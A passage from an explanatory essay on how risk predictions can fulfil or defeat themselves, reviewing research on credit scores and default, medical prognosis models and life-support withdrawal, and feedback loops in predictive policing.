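Garmaise and Natividad also looked at people whose banks had all given them the worst grade. They attribute 25 to 65% of the subsequent fall in borrowing to the grade itself and the rest to whatever caused their financial trouble. These percentages aren't comparable to Duarte and Fonseca's 13%, which is about how often people default.

Less credit does not always lead to more default. *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2023) studied applicants to a high-cost British lender. Taking a loan there lowered a person's credit score and the amount they could later borrow from banks, but it did not affect how well they repaid. A 2016 draft, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, had reported that the loan increased default for the average applicant, so the result seems sensitive to the analysis. The loan also gave people money when they needed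 it, which may have offset the harm from the lower score.

The British loans did not affect the scores or bank credit of people lenders already considered high-risk, probably because these people had little bank credit to lose. The yellow grades on HOLC's maps may have done more harm than the red ones for a similar reason. In Duarte and Fonseca's study, the people who suffered had damaged records but were still applying for loans. The most vulnerable borrowers may be those with damaged records who can still get credit and depend on it.

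Fresh Start, a federal program for student borrowers, provides another test. It changed the status of about 1.9 million people's student loans from "defaulted" to "current", which raised their credit scores by an average of 54 points in late 2022. According to Fintech Takes, a newsletter, the CFPB found no effect on how often these people fell behind on other loans. If a five-point change in score always changed the default rate by 3.2 percentage points, a 54-point rise would have cut it by about 35 percentage points. These borrowers had badly damaged records, so they should have responded to the higher scores if the effect worked equally in both directions.

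A higher credit score can also cause default. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava, Paradkar and Zhang followed people who took out online loans, often to pay off their credit cards. Their card balances fell by 42% compared with those of similar neighbors, and their scores rose by 21 points. Banks then raised their card limits. Within a year the balances were back to their old level, and the borrowers still owed the online loan. An earlier version of the paper, by Chava and Paradkar, reports a significant increase in credit card defaults. The higher scores were partly self-defeating, because they brought people more credit than they could handle.

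No single number can convert score points into defaults, because the effect depends on whether the change moves someone across a lender's cutoff, what other credit they have, and whether they use new credit to get through a bad month or to take on more debt. Short studies can also miss harm, which took three years to appear in Peru. The best evidence for a self-fulfilling effect concerns people with damaged records whose scores or grades fall, and the evidence that raising scores prevents defaults is weaker.

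### Do riskier borrowers choose costlier loans?

People who pay high interest default more often, but this could be because risky borrowers choose expensive loans. Someone who suspects they will soon lose their job may prefer a long loan with low monthly payments, even at a higher interest rate. Their default would then come from the job loss, which the lender could not foresee.

*Adverse Selection on Maturity* found that riskier borrowers preferred longer loans at Lending Club, an online lender that introduced them in stages. The study compares people who took the same short loan, in the same risk category and on the same terms, before and after a longer one became available. Those who took it afterward defaulted less, as expected if some riskier borrowers had chosen the longer loan instead. Since both groups had the same loan, its terms can't explain the difference.

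A simple comparison of cheap and expensive loans will therefore overstate the harm from high interest. But this kind of choice does not explain why defaults rise just past the 14-day cutoff, because people on either side of it were similar when they applied. If those with lower scores then accept more expensive loans because lenders offer them nothing better, that is one way the score causes default.

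People could still have sorted themselves around the cutoff. Careful shoppers who know the rule might finish their applications within 14 days, and they probably default less, so the people just past the cutoff would have been riskier to begin with. The lack of any difference among people with clean records is only weak evidence against this, since they rarely default anyway. In Peru, sorting is very unlikely because borrowers would have had to predict small movements in the exchange rate.

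Credit scores do contain a lot of information. Matsudaira, Monarrez and Ritter (2026), in *Graduate Student Loan Performance and Implications for the New Federal Lending Limits*, examined people who took out federal loans for graduate school and began repaying them between 2011 and 2016. A credit score from before enrollment predicted default better than the degree, the program's typical earnings or anything else they examined. The government did not set the terms of these loans by credit score, so the score can't have caused the defaults by making the loans more expensive. It could still have affected the borrowers' other debts, jobs and housing, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the relationship.

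Congress capped federal lending to graduate students in 2025, and many will now turn to private lenders, who, unlike the government, use credit scores. Matsudaira and colleagues found that among students with low or no scores, those in high-earning programs default far less often than those in low-earning ones. If private lenders reject every student with a low or missing score, the study's records will be among the last evidence of how many would have repaid.

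### Erasing default records

If a bad record causes some defaults, a government could try to prevent those defaults by erasing the record. Chile did this in February 2012, when a new law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. The law covered anyone whose defaults at the end of 2011 added up to less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans but not on store cards and other debts. According to press reports, the law was partly a response to the 2010 earthquake, which had left many people in financial trouble.

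In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used a random forest to predict each borrower's risk with and without the erased records, which approximates how the law changed banks' predictions. Predicted risk fell for many people with erased defaults but rose for 61% of all borrowers, because lenders could no longer tell which borrowers had erased defaults.

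To see why, suppose 100 people with past defaults have a 20% risk of defaulting again, and 300 similar people without past defaults have a 4% risk. Once the records are gone, a lender can't tell the two groups apart and predicts the average risk of 8% for everyone. The first group's predicted risk falls by more than half, while the second group's doubles.

Borrowing rose by about 12% among people whose predicted risk fell and dropped by 6.4% among those whose predicted risk rose. The second group was larger and had borrowed more to begin with, so total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The people whose predicted risk rose most borrowed small amounts, were poorer than average and were less likely to own a home. Apart from having no defaults, they resembled the people the law was meant to help.

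Interest rates on small loans also rose after the law. The median went from 26% to about 31%, and reached almost 35% within a year, while rates on larger loans did not change. Liberman and colleagues could not see the rates on individual loans, so they couldn't tell exactly who paid more. But most new borrowers had no defaults, which suggests that many people with good records paid higher rates.

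If forecasts were strongly self-fulfilling, defaults should have fallen among the people who now looked safer and risen among those who now looked riskier. Liberman and colleagues found only slight changes in actual default costs and could not rule out no change at all. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but they followed borrowers for only about six months after each set of records, compared with two years in Duarte and Fonseca's study and three in Peru. Chile's law also changed how much people borrowed, which can itself affect default.

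After the deletion, new defaults still went into the registry, and within three years it contained almost as many people as it had before the law. Some of them were people whose earlier defaults Chile had erased. This may mean that the old records correctly marked them as higher risk, or simply that a clean record does not raise a person's income.

In the United States, the credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts below $500 in April 2023. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared people with debts just below and just above $500 and found no evidence that the deletion helped over the next two years. According to the Lown Institute's *The paradox of medical debt relief*, the two groups' average credit scores differed by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

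The CFPB's earlier report, *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports*, was more encouraging. It found that scores rose by an average of 25 points after medical debts disappeared from people's reports between 2012 and 2020. But it followed the same people over time, and some of them may have been recovering financially when the debts disappeared, which could also have raised their scores. The comparison at $500 better separates the effect of deletion from the effect of recovery, although it applies only to people with debts of about that size.

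The medical debt result provides little evidence about whether scores cause default, because deleting the debts barely changed the scores. Duarte and colleagues found that medical debts add minimal information to a scoring model that already has the rest of a person's record. Deleting uninformative marks harms nobody but changes few lending decisions. Chile deleted informative marks, which changed lending decisions and harmed people with good records.

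### Ranking borrowers or forecasting defaults

A credit score can look better because of the defaults it causes, but Duarte and Fonseca show that this depends on how people judge the score. Developers who want accurate forecasts have a reason to limit self-fulfilling defaults, while those who want to separate defaulters from everyone else do not, because each default among people with low scores makes the separation look better.

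Suppose a score divides 200 borrowers into a safer group and a riskier group of 100 each. If the score itself had no effect on repayment, 5 people in the safer group would default and 95 would repay, while 20 in the riskier group would default and 80 would repay. In total, 25 would default and 175 would repay.

The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, with a tie counting as half. Here the defaulter is in the riskier group and the repayer in the safer one with a probability of 20/25 × 95/175, or about 43%. They are in the same group, and so tied, about 47% of the time. The AUC is therefore 0.43 plus half of 0.47, or about 0.67. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

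Now suppose that lenders respond to the score by charging the riskier group more, and that group's default rate rises to 25%. The five additional defaulters are all people the score had already ranked as risky, so the AUC rises to about 0.70, even though the score contains no new information about anyone.

Suppose the lender knows the new default rates and forecasts them exactly. For a group with default rate p, the mean squared error of a correct forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the safer group. For the riskier group, the error rises from 0.16 at a default rate of 20% to 0.1875 at 25%, because outcomes are harder to predict as the rate gets closer to 50%. The average over both groups rises from about 0.104 to 0.118, so the forecasts have become less accurate even though they are calibrated.

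The table adds a case in which better loan terms reduce the riskier group's default rate to 15%.

| Default rate in the riskier group | Defaults among 200 borrowers | AUC (higher is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 0.64 | 0.088 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.67 | 0.104 |
| 25% | 30 | 0.70 | 0.118 |

A developer judged on ranking gets a better evaluation because of the five defaults that the score caused, and would get a worse one for preventing five. Squared error has the opposite effect, so both measures can reward steering, but in different directions.

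Squared error favors borrowers in this example only because default is fairly rare. If 60% of a group would default without the score and the score raised this to 80%, the error of a correct forecast would fall from 0.24 to 0.16.

Ranking can have this effect even if developers don't want defaults. Suppose an analyst refits a scoring formula with data on people who have derogatory marks. Those just past the 14-day cutoff have one more counted inquiry and default 3.2 percentage points more often. The analyst may conclude that the extra inquiry is a sign of risk and penalize it more heavily in the next version of the score, even though the formula's way of counting inquiries caused the difference.

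Credit scores rank borrowers, so it is natural to judge them by how well they rank. A score of 620 has a squared error only after a lender converts it into a probability of default. Independent researchers use ranking too, and *Predicting Consumer Default* compares its own machine learning model with conventional scores by how well each ranks borrowers. A self-fulfilling effect can make the conventional score look better in this comparison, because lenders acted on that score and not on the new model.

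The same problem affects estimates of how often scores are wrong. *Credit Scores* finds that scores place 41% of consumers in a risk category that doesn't match their actual probability of default. Of the people in the subprime category, 22% behaved like borrowers in the next safer one. But someone who belonged in the safer category and defaulted because of subprime terms would look correctly classified. The true share of mistakes could therefore be higher than 41%.

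## How borrowers and lenders adapt to credit scores

Seeing a credit score can change a borrower's behavior before any lender acts on it. In June 2015 Sallie Mae, an American student lender, began showing customers their FICO scores on its website. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) used the launch to run an experiment with 406,994 borrowers. All of them could log in to see their scores, but a randomly chosen 90% also got quarterly email notices that an updated score was available. The emails did not include the score, which borrowers saw when they logged in, along with two reasons for it, such as a late payment.

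A year later, 17.5% of the borrowers who did not get the emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. Among those who did, the rate was 0.7 percentage points lower and the average score was 0.7 points higher. A low score is in effect a forecast of missed payments, so the forecast was self-defeating for about seven borrowers in every thousand.

The effect is small partly because the emails raised the share of borrowers who viewed their score in the first year by only 8 percentage points. If those additional viewers account for the whole effect, seeing the score cut their rate of late payment by 9 points, or roughly half. But a quarterly email from a lender may also remind people to pay, and 48% of the recipients opened at least one. Homonoff and colleagues stopped the emails to a separate group after three quarters and found that these borrowers did just as well a year later.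 This suggests that further reminders made no difference, but the first three emails may still have worked as reminders, so the 9-point figure may be too high.

Borrowers with scores between 600 and 638 responded most. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for everyone else. Those with lower scores were often already 90 days behind and may have been unable to catch up. In a survey, people who got the emails were less likely to overestimate their score, but they knew no more about finance in general. Perhaps they paid on time because their score was worse than they had thought, but fewer than 1% of borrowers answered the survey. The effect on late payments faded and was no longer statistically significant after two years, while the gain in scores mostly lasted.

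Paying on time improves a credit score and is also the behavior the score is supposed to predict. The usual assumption in strategic classification research, that people look safer without becoming safer, therefore fails here.

### Loans that exist to raise a score

Some people try to raise their score with a credit-builder loan, which works as a savings plan. The St. Louis Community Credit Union, for example, puts $600 in a locked account instead of giving it to the customer upfront. The customer pays in about $54 a month for a year, and the credit union releases $50 as soon as each payment arrives. The loan costs about $48 in total and gives the customer a year of recorded payments, which credit bureaus treat like payments on an ordinary loan.

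Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, studied more than 1,500 members of this credit union who were interested in such a loan. They told a randomly chosen group to complete about an hour of online lessons before getting the loan. Only six people started the lessons, and the staff didn't enforce the requirement, but it still discouraged many people from borrowing. Within 18 months, 12% of this group had taken the loan, compared with 30% of the others. A difference in later scores between the two groups would therefore show the loan's effect.

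On average there was no difference, because the loan helped some members and hurt others. After six months, easier access to the loan had raised scores by about 15 points among the third of members with the least installment borrowing, such as car loans, and lowered them by about 17 points among the third with the most. The exact sizes are uncertain, since *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft revised in 2020, put them at +23 and −13. The effects on people who took the loan because of the easier access must be several times larger.

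Members of the second group were trying to look like safer borrowers, but they missed more payments, mostly on loans they already had, so their scores fell. This is surprising because the credit union returned $50 of every $54 within minutes. Burke and colleagues suggest that these members didn't anticipate how tight money would be, or were overconfident about making the payments.

The scores of people who took the loan rose by 11 points relative to those of people who didn't. Since the loan had no effect on average, most of these borrowers would have improved anyway. A lender that advertises the loan with before-and-after scores is therefore misleading its customers. But the choice to take one is useful information about a person, and Burke and colleagues propose that credit bureaus list these loans separately so that other lenders can see who took one.

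If bureaus record a savings plan as a loan, scores might also become worse at predicting default. The draft tested this by checking how well members' scores after 12 months ranked them by missed payments at 18 months. Among those with the most installment borrowing, the AUC was 0.84 with easy access to the loan and 0.89 without it. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the sample as a whole showed no difference. Another early version of *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reported in its abstract that the scores' predictive power was intact. The published article moved the test to an appendix because the data were too limited for a firm answer, so the result is at most a hint.

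### The 620 cutoff

Before the 2008 crisis, American mortgage borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those with scores just below it. A slightly higher score should mean slightly less risk, so lenders must have treated the two groups differently, though economists disagree about why.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, blamed lax screening of borrowers on securitization, the practice of bundling loans and selling them to investors. Investors were wary of scores below 620, so a lender could more easily sell a loan to someone with a score of 621 than to someone with 619. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check what the score leaves out, such as whether the applicant's income is stable.

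Keys and colleagues studied subprime loans for which borrowers had provided little proof of income. There were more than twice as many securitized loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it, and those above the line defaulted 10 to 25% more often within two years. The average default rate was 5%, so the difference was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans with full documentation had a similar cutoff at 600 but no significant difference in defaults. This fits the explanation that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when loans were easier to sell, because lenders have less to find out when borrowers provide full paperwork.

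*Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) traces the 620 cutoff to instructions Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac asked for a basic review of applicants with scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae set similar tiers. Both companies still bought loans to people below 620, and both built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used, even for loans they meant to keep. Lenders would then have checked applicants above 620 less carefully whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

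Such a rule can make business sense, as a simplified version of Bubb and Kaufman's model shows. Suppose a thorough check costs $500 and catches half of the applicants who would default, and each default costs the lender $20,000. For an applicant with default risk r, the check saves 0.5 × r × $20,000 on average, so it pays for itself only if r is above 5%. Take 1,000 applicants with a risk just above 5%. About 50 of them would default and the check catches 25, so the lender makes 975 loans, of which 25, or 2.6%, default. Another 1,000 applicants have slightly better scores and a risk just below 5%. The lender skips the check and lends to all of them, and about 5% default.

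Both explanations predict more defaults just above the line, but only the first requires lenders to sell a larger share of their loans there. Keys and colleagues couldn't measure that share because their main data contained only securitized loans. Bubb and Kaufman also had data on loans that lenders kept. For loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share sold did not rise. For larger loans, which went almost entirely to private investors, defaults jumped by 3.4 points and the share sold rose by only 2 points, from about 81%. Lenders also kept using the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for securitized mortgages had shut down.

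Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had combined two separate markets, so loans meant for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hid a jump among loans meant for private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets weren't separate, because 18% of the loans in their sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

The two sides also disagree about what predatory lending laws in New Jersey and Georgia show. Keys and colleagues found that the differences at 620 shrank while the laws made loans harder to sell, and returned when the states repealed them. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws restricted risky lending directly, which would affect defaults regardless of loan sales. They also found no change in the share of loans sold.

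Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case. The jump in defaults at a credit score of 620 is good evidence that lenders relaxed their checks above that score, but it can't show that resale was the reason. It also doesn't show that resale was harmless, since resale could have made lenders less careful both above and below 620.

Under either explanation, a passing score was partly self-defeating, because lenders trusted it and checked less. This could happen without any change in borrowers' finances. Lenders' closer checks below 620 screened out some applicants who would have defaulted, so the loan data included more such borrowers above 620.

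### Default models and the mortgage crisis

A default model learns from loans that lenders have already screened, so it can fail when the screening changes. In the example above, a model trained on the checked loans would predict a default rate of 2.6%. If lenders then stopped checking, the actual rate would nearly double, even though the applicants and their scores were the same.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that subprime mortgage lenders increasingly set interest rates by numbers that investors could see. In 1997, a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on securitized loans. By 2006, they explained almost 50%. Lenders seemed to be making less use of what they could learn by talking to the applicant or examining the property.

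Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized fewer loans, and applied it to later ones. The model predicted too few defaults from 2001 on, and its error grew as securitization spread. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments or little documentation, whom lenders most need to investigate. As a check, they fitted a model to loans from the first part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was close to zero, so such models did not become inaccurate just because a year or two had passed.

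Falling house prices do not seem to explain all of the error, because the model also predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model over time and added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, about half of the error remained. This adjustment could miss price differences within states, and other lending practices changed in the same years, so reduced screening may explain less than half of the error.

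The published version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) emphasizes that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. Here the lenders gamed the model, though applicants are usually the ones who do. Credit scores contributed indirectly, because an investor who never meets the borrower needs a number to judge the loan by. Once the sale depends on that number, the lender gains little by learning anything else about the borrower.

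### Refused applicants

A lender's records show when an approved borrower defaults, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lenders therefore tend to correct forecasts that are too optimistic and keep those that are too pessimistic.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into 100 types by traits such as job and debt. Every type has a true default risk of 8%, but the lender doesn't know this. It has records on 25 past borrowers of each type and refuses any type with a default rate of 15% or more. By chance alone, about 14 types will have at least four defaults (16%), and the lender will stop lending to them. About 12 others will have no defaults and look safe. The lender keeps lending to those, sees some of them default, and raises its forecast. It gets no new data on the 14 refused types, so their forecasts don't change when it refits the model.

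If the lender had records on 100 past borrowers of each type instead of 25, it would wrongly refuse only about one type. A lender is more likely to refuse people by mistake when it has less data on them, and after refusing them it doesn't get the data that would correct the mistake.

Credit records are thinner for some groups than for others. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) describes how Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson tested credit scores with data on 50 million people. The scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth than for people with higher incomes. Scoring models tuned to these groups did hardly any better, so the main problem was the data rather than the formula. Many of these people had short or patchy records, in which one missed payment from years ago counts for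 a lot. Blattner and Nelson estimate that fuller records could remove half of the accuracy gap.

They also had to judge how accurate the scores were for people whose mortgage applications had failed, so they looked at how the same people had repaid other debts, such as car loans. Repayment of those debts closely tracks mortgage default. Lenders can use this method too, but only if somebody else has already lent to the applicant. A lender can also assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same score. That assumption makes them look too safe if a loan officer turned them away for a good reason that isn't in the file.

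The direct solution is to lend to some of these people and see who repays, which Blattner says some financial technology companies do. Suppose each repaid loan earns the lender $100 and each default costs it $600. If the lender makes 100 loans to one of the wrongly refused types, 92 people repay and 8 default, for a profit of $4,400. If its forecast of a 16% default rate had been right, it would have lost $1,200. The possible profit is larger than the possible loss, but once these borrowers have a good record, competitors can see it too and offer them loans. Burke and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may invest too little in such information because others benefit from it.

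More than 30 million American adults don't use formal credit. Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson (2022), in *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimate that most of these adults value credit at more than it would cost to provide. The paper describes a "no history trap", in which a lender can't tell a safe person with a blank record from a risky one, so it charges both a price based on the average risk. The safe person finds this too expensive, doesn't borrow, and still has a blank record the following year. Commercial scores don't solve the problem, because developers typically train them on people who did borrow.

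In one model, people with blank credit records would gain if credit bureaus had to delete old information sooner. Presumably the blank records would then include more people who had once repaid a loan. But some loans to other people would become more expensive or disappear, and Chile's deletion of default records had similar drawbacks.

These estimates depend on the assumption that the price of a loan doesn't affect whether a given person defaults. The evidence that low scores cause some defaults suggests that it does, at least for people with damaged records. If high prices caused some of the defaults in the data, the model overstates how risky those borrowers would be on better terms, and even more people may be worth lending to.

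Refusals can also reduce the number of people who apply. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender that sees repayment only for the applicants it approves, and groups that gradually stop applying when they are often refused. When they required the lender to approve creditworthy applicants from two groups at equal rates, 15 to 26% of each group never got a loan, and women applied less and less. When they penalized the lender for differences in wealth between the groups, almost everyone got loans, and the lender made two thirds of the maximum profit.

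Palit and colleagues assumed that refusals discourage applications, so their simulation can show the effects of such discouragement but is not evidence that it happens. A group that stops applying produces no repayment records and no refusals, so a regulator who checks only refusal rates could see an improvement while the group loses access to credit.

The favorable result for the second rule is less informative because borrowers in the simulation become wealthier if they repay and lose nothing if they default, so more lending can only help them. Real borrowers who default damage their credit records and can lose their homes. In St. Louis, even a $54 monthly payment made some people fall behind on their other loans.

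## Risk predictions in hospitals, policing and schools

A rejected borrower who would have repaid can sometimes prove it by repaying a loan from another lender. But when doctors withhold treatment because a patient is predicted to die, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction, even if treatment would have saved them. In policing, patrols sent to areas with high predicted crime can change where police record crime more than how much crime there is. In Wisconsin schools, warnings that a pupil might drop out had little measurable effect on whether the pupil graduated.

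### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors often treat high-risk patients more aggressively, such as by giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, they may instead reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate model used this way can harm patients and then seem even more accurate.

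Their main example is a cancer center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor has been growing, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. People with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they don't get the treatment. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the center is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would help most.

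Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind and the center treats only those with a predicted survival above 50%.

| Tumor | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survival once the center follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's ranking accuracy (AUC) rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that checks only ranking accuracy would consider the model a success.

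Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume in their proofs that the model sorts patients into two groups and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects, the AUC cannot fall, however accurate the model was at first. But a higher AUC can reflect better care. If the center had treated nobody before, the AUC would rise because patients with slow-growing tumors were now getting radiotherapy and living longer.

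A hospital that relies on the AUC might also drop a good model. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have heart attacks, and a new model prompts doctors to give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. If the groups are the same size, the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56, because the groups' heart attack rates are now closer, at 15% and 10%.

Calibration is more informative here. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% survived, so it is no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated once doctors follow it, then each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different one that doesn't change the predicted outcome. For the 40% forecast to stay correct, the center would have to keep treating these patients,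 or the radiotherapy would have to have no effect on their survival. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

This conclusion goes a little too far, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If radiotherapy did not affect the survival of people with fast-growing tumors, withholding it would spare 100 patients the side effects, as the center intended, and the model would stay calibrated.

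The result also depends on whether "before" means before the first model or before a later one. Suppose the center refits the model to its new data, so that it predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumors. These patients still get no radiotherapy and 20% of them still survive, so the refitted model is calibrated both before and after its release. Its release changes nothing because the harm came earlier, when the first model led the center to stop giving these patients radiotherapy.

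Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that American and European regulators plan to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance, which would not protect patients from such models. They recommend a trial that lets randomly chosen caregivers see the predictions and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### Predicting death after cardiac arrest

The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, and the paper uses no patient data. The clinical evidence on withdrawing life support mostly concerns forecasts by doctors, not software. Many people remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Most of those who die do so after doctors expect a poor recovery and withdraw life support. These deaths go into the records as poor outcomes. Researchers may use the records to work out which test results predict poor outcomes, and doctors may use those results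 to decide when to withdraw life support from later patients.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients in Pittsburgh. These patients had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. About three experts judged each case. In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued. In 16%, all of them thought so.

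A 1% chance is small, and the experts agreed on a chance of 10% or more in only 18 cases, so most of the doctors' predictions were probably right. But the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The timing of the withdrawals is also worrying. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prospects happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injuries, mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to arrange organ donation.

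Researchers need patients whose doctors kept treating them to test a warning sign fairly. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and stayed on life support for the first four weeks unless they died. A third of them had a good outcome a year later. One standard warning sign is that a patient's pupils don't react to light and their eyes don't blink when touched. Of the 29 tested patients who went on to do well, 5 had this sign in the first week. If doctors had withdrawn life support from everyone with the sign, those five would probably have died, and the sign would have seemed infallible.

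Combining signs worked much better. No patient with two or more of them within 14 days had a good outcome. Only 33 patients did well, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9%. The doctors also knew the test results, which could have influenced later care. The main analysis leaves out 39 patients whose life support ended earlier, but their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly. Goetze and colleagues conclude that a self-fulfilling prophecy probably isn't the main explanation for their findings, though they can't rule it out.

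### Two districts with the same amount of crime

A hospital knows which of its patients have died, but police learn of many crimes only if an officer is there to see them. If a forecast leads police to send more officers to a district, they can therefore record more crimes there even if it has no more crime than other districts. Lenders have a similar problem because they don't see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

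In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model such a loop with one officer, two districts and an urn. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that color, but it doesn't record crimes in the other district.

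Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The officer will go to A on about 60% of days and find about 60% of the new crimes there. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, and they don't correct the forecast toward an even split.

Luck matters too, especially when there are few records to begin with. If two identical districts each start with one recorded crime, every long-run split of the patrols between them is equally likely. There is a 50% chance that one district will end up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

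Even a slight difference in crime rates creates a runaway loop. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, the department will eventually send the officer to B practically every day. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go to A on 48% of days and to B on 52%.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports reflected the true crime rates and counted as much as the crimes officers find, B would get 53.6% of the patrols in the long run instead of the correct 52.4%, according to a formula that Ensign and colleagues derive. The loop would nearly disappear. But when they simulated PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. In reality, the share of crimes that residents report also varies by neighborhood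 and type of crime.

Their remedy is to ignore some of the crimes that officers find. Suppose officers spend 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, and find a crime on a tenth of the days in each, so they record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department then throws out 90% of the records from A, because it sent 90% of the patrols there, and 10% of the records from B. This leaves nine from each district, which matches their equal crime rates. In simulations with PredPol, this correction brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates, although they remained noisy. The correction works only if officers find crimes in proportion to how many there are and still patrol B sometimes.

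### Simulated and real patrols

The best-known evidence for the loop in a real city is a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They fed Oakland's police records of drug crimes into PredPol's published algorithm to see where it would have sent officers. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find additional crimes where the algorithm sent them, it recommended those places more and more.

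Lum and Isaac's estimate of where drug crime occurs is open to question because it relies on where likely drug users live. But *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from HRDAG, the human rights research group where they worked, points out that their finding about feedback doesn't depend on this estimate. Even if police records are representative at first, they stop being so once officers find more crime wherever the algorithm sends them.

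Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's reply that it left drug crimes out of its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Oakland simulation therefore shows what the algorithm could do with data prone to this problem, not what it did in the cities that used it.

A randomized trial of the algorithm in Los Angeles used reports of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Each day from late 2011 to early 2013, officers in a police division were randomly assigned a patrol map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found about twice as many arrests in the areas the algorithm picked as in those the analysts picked. But the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and the number of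 arrests per crime was no higher. The racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with an analyst's map.

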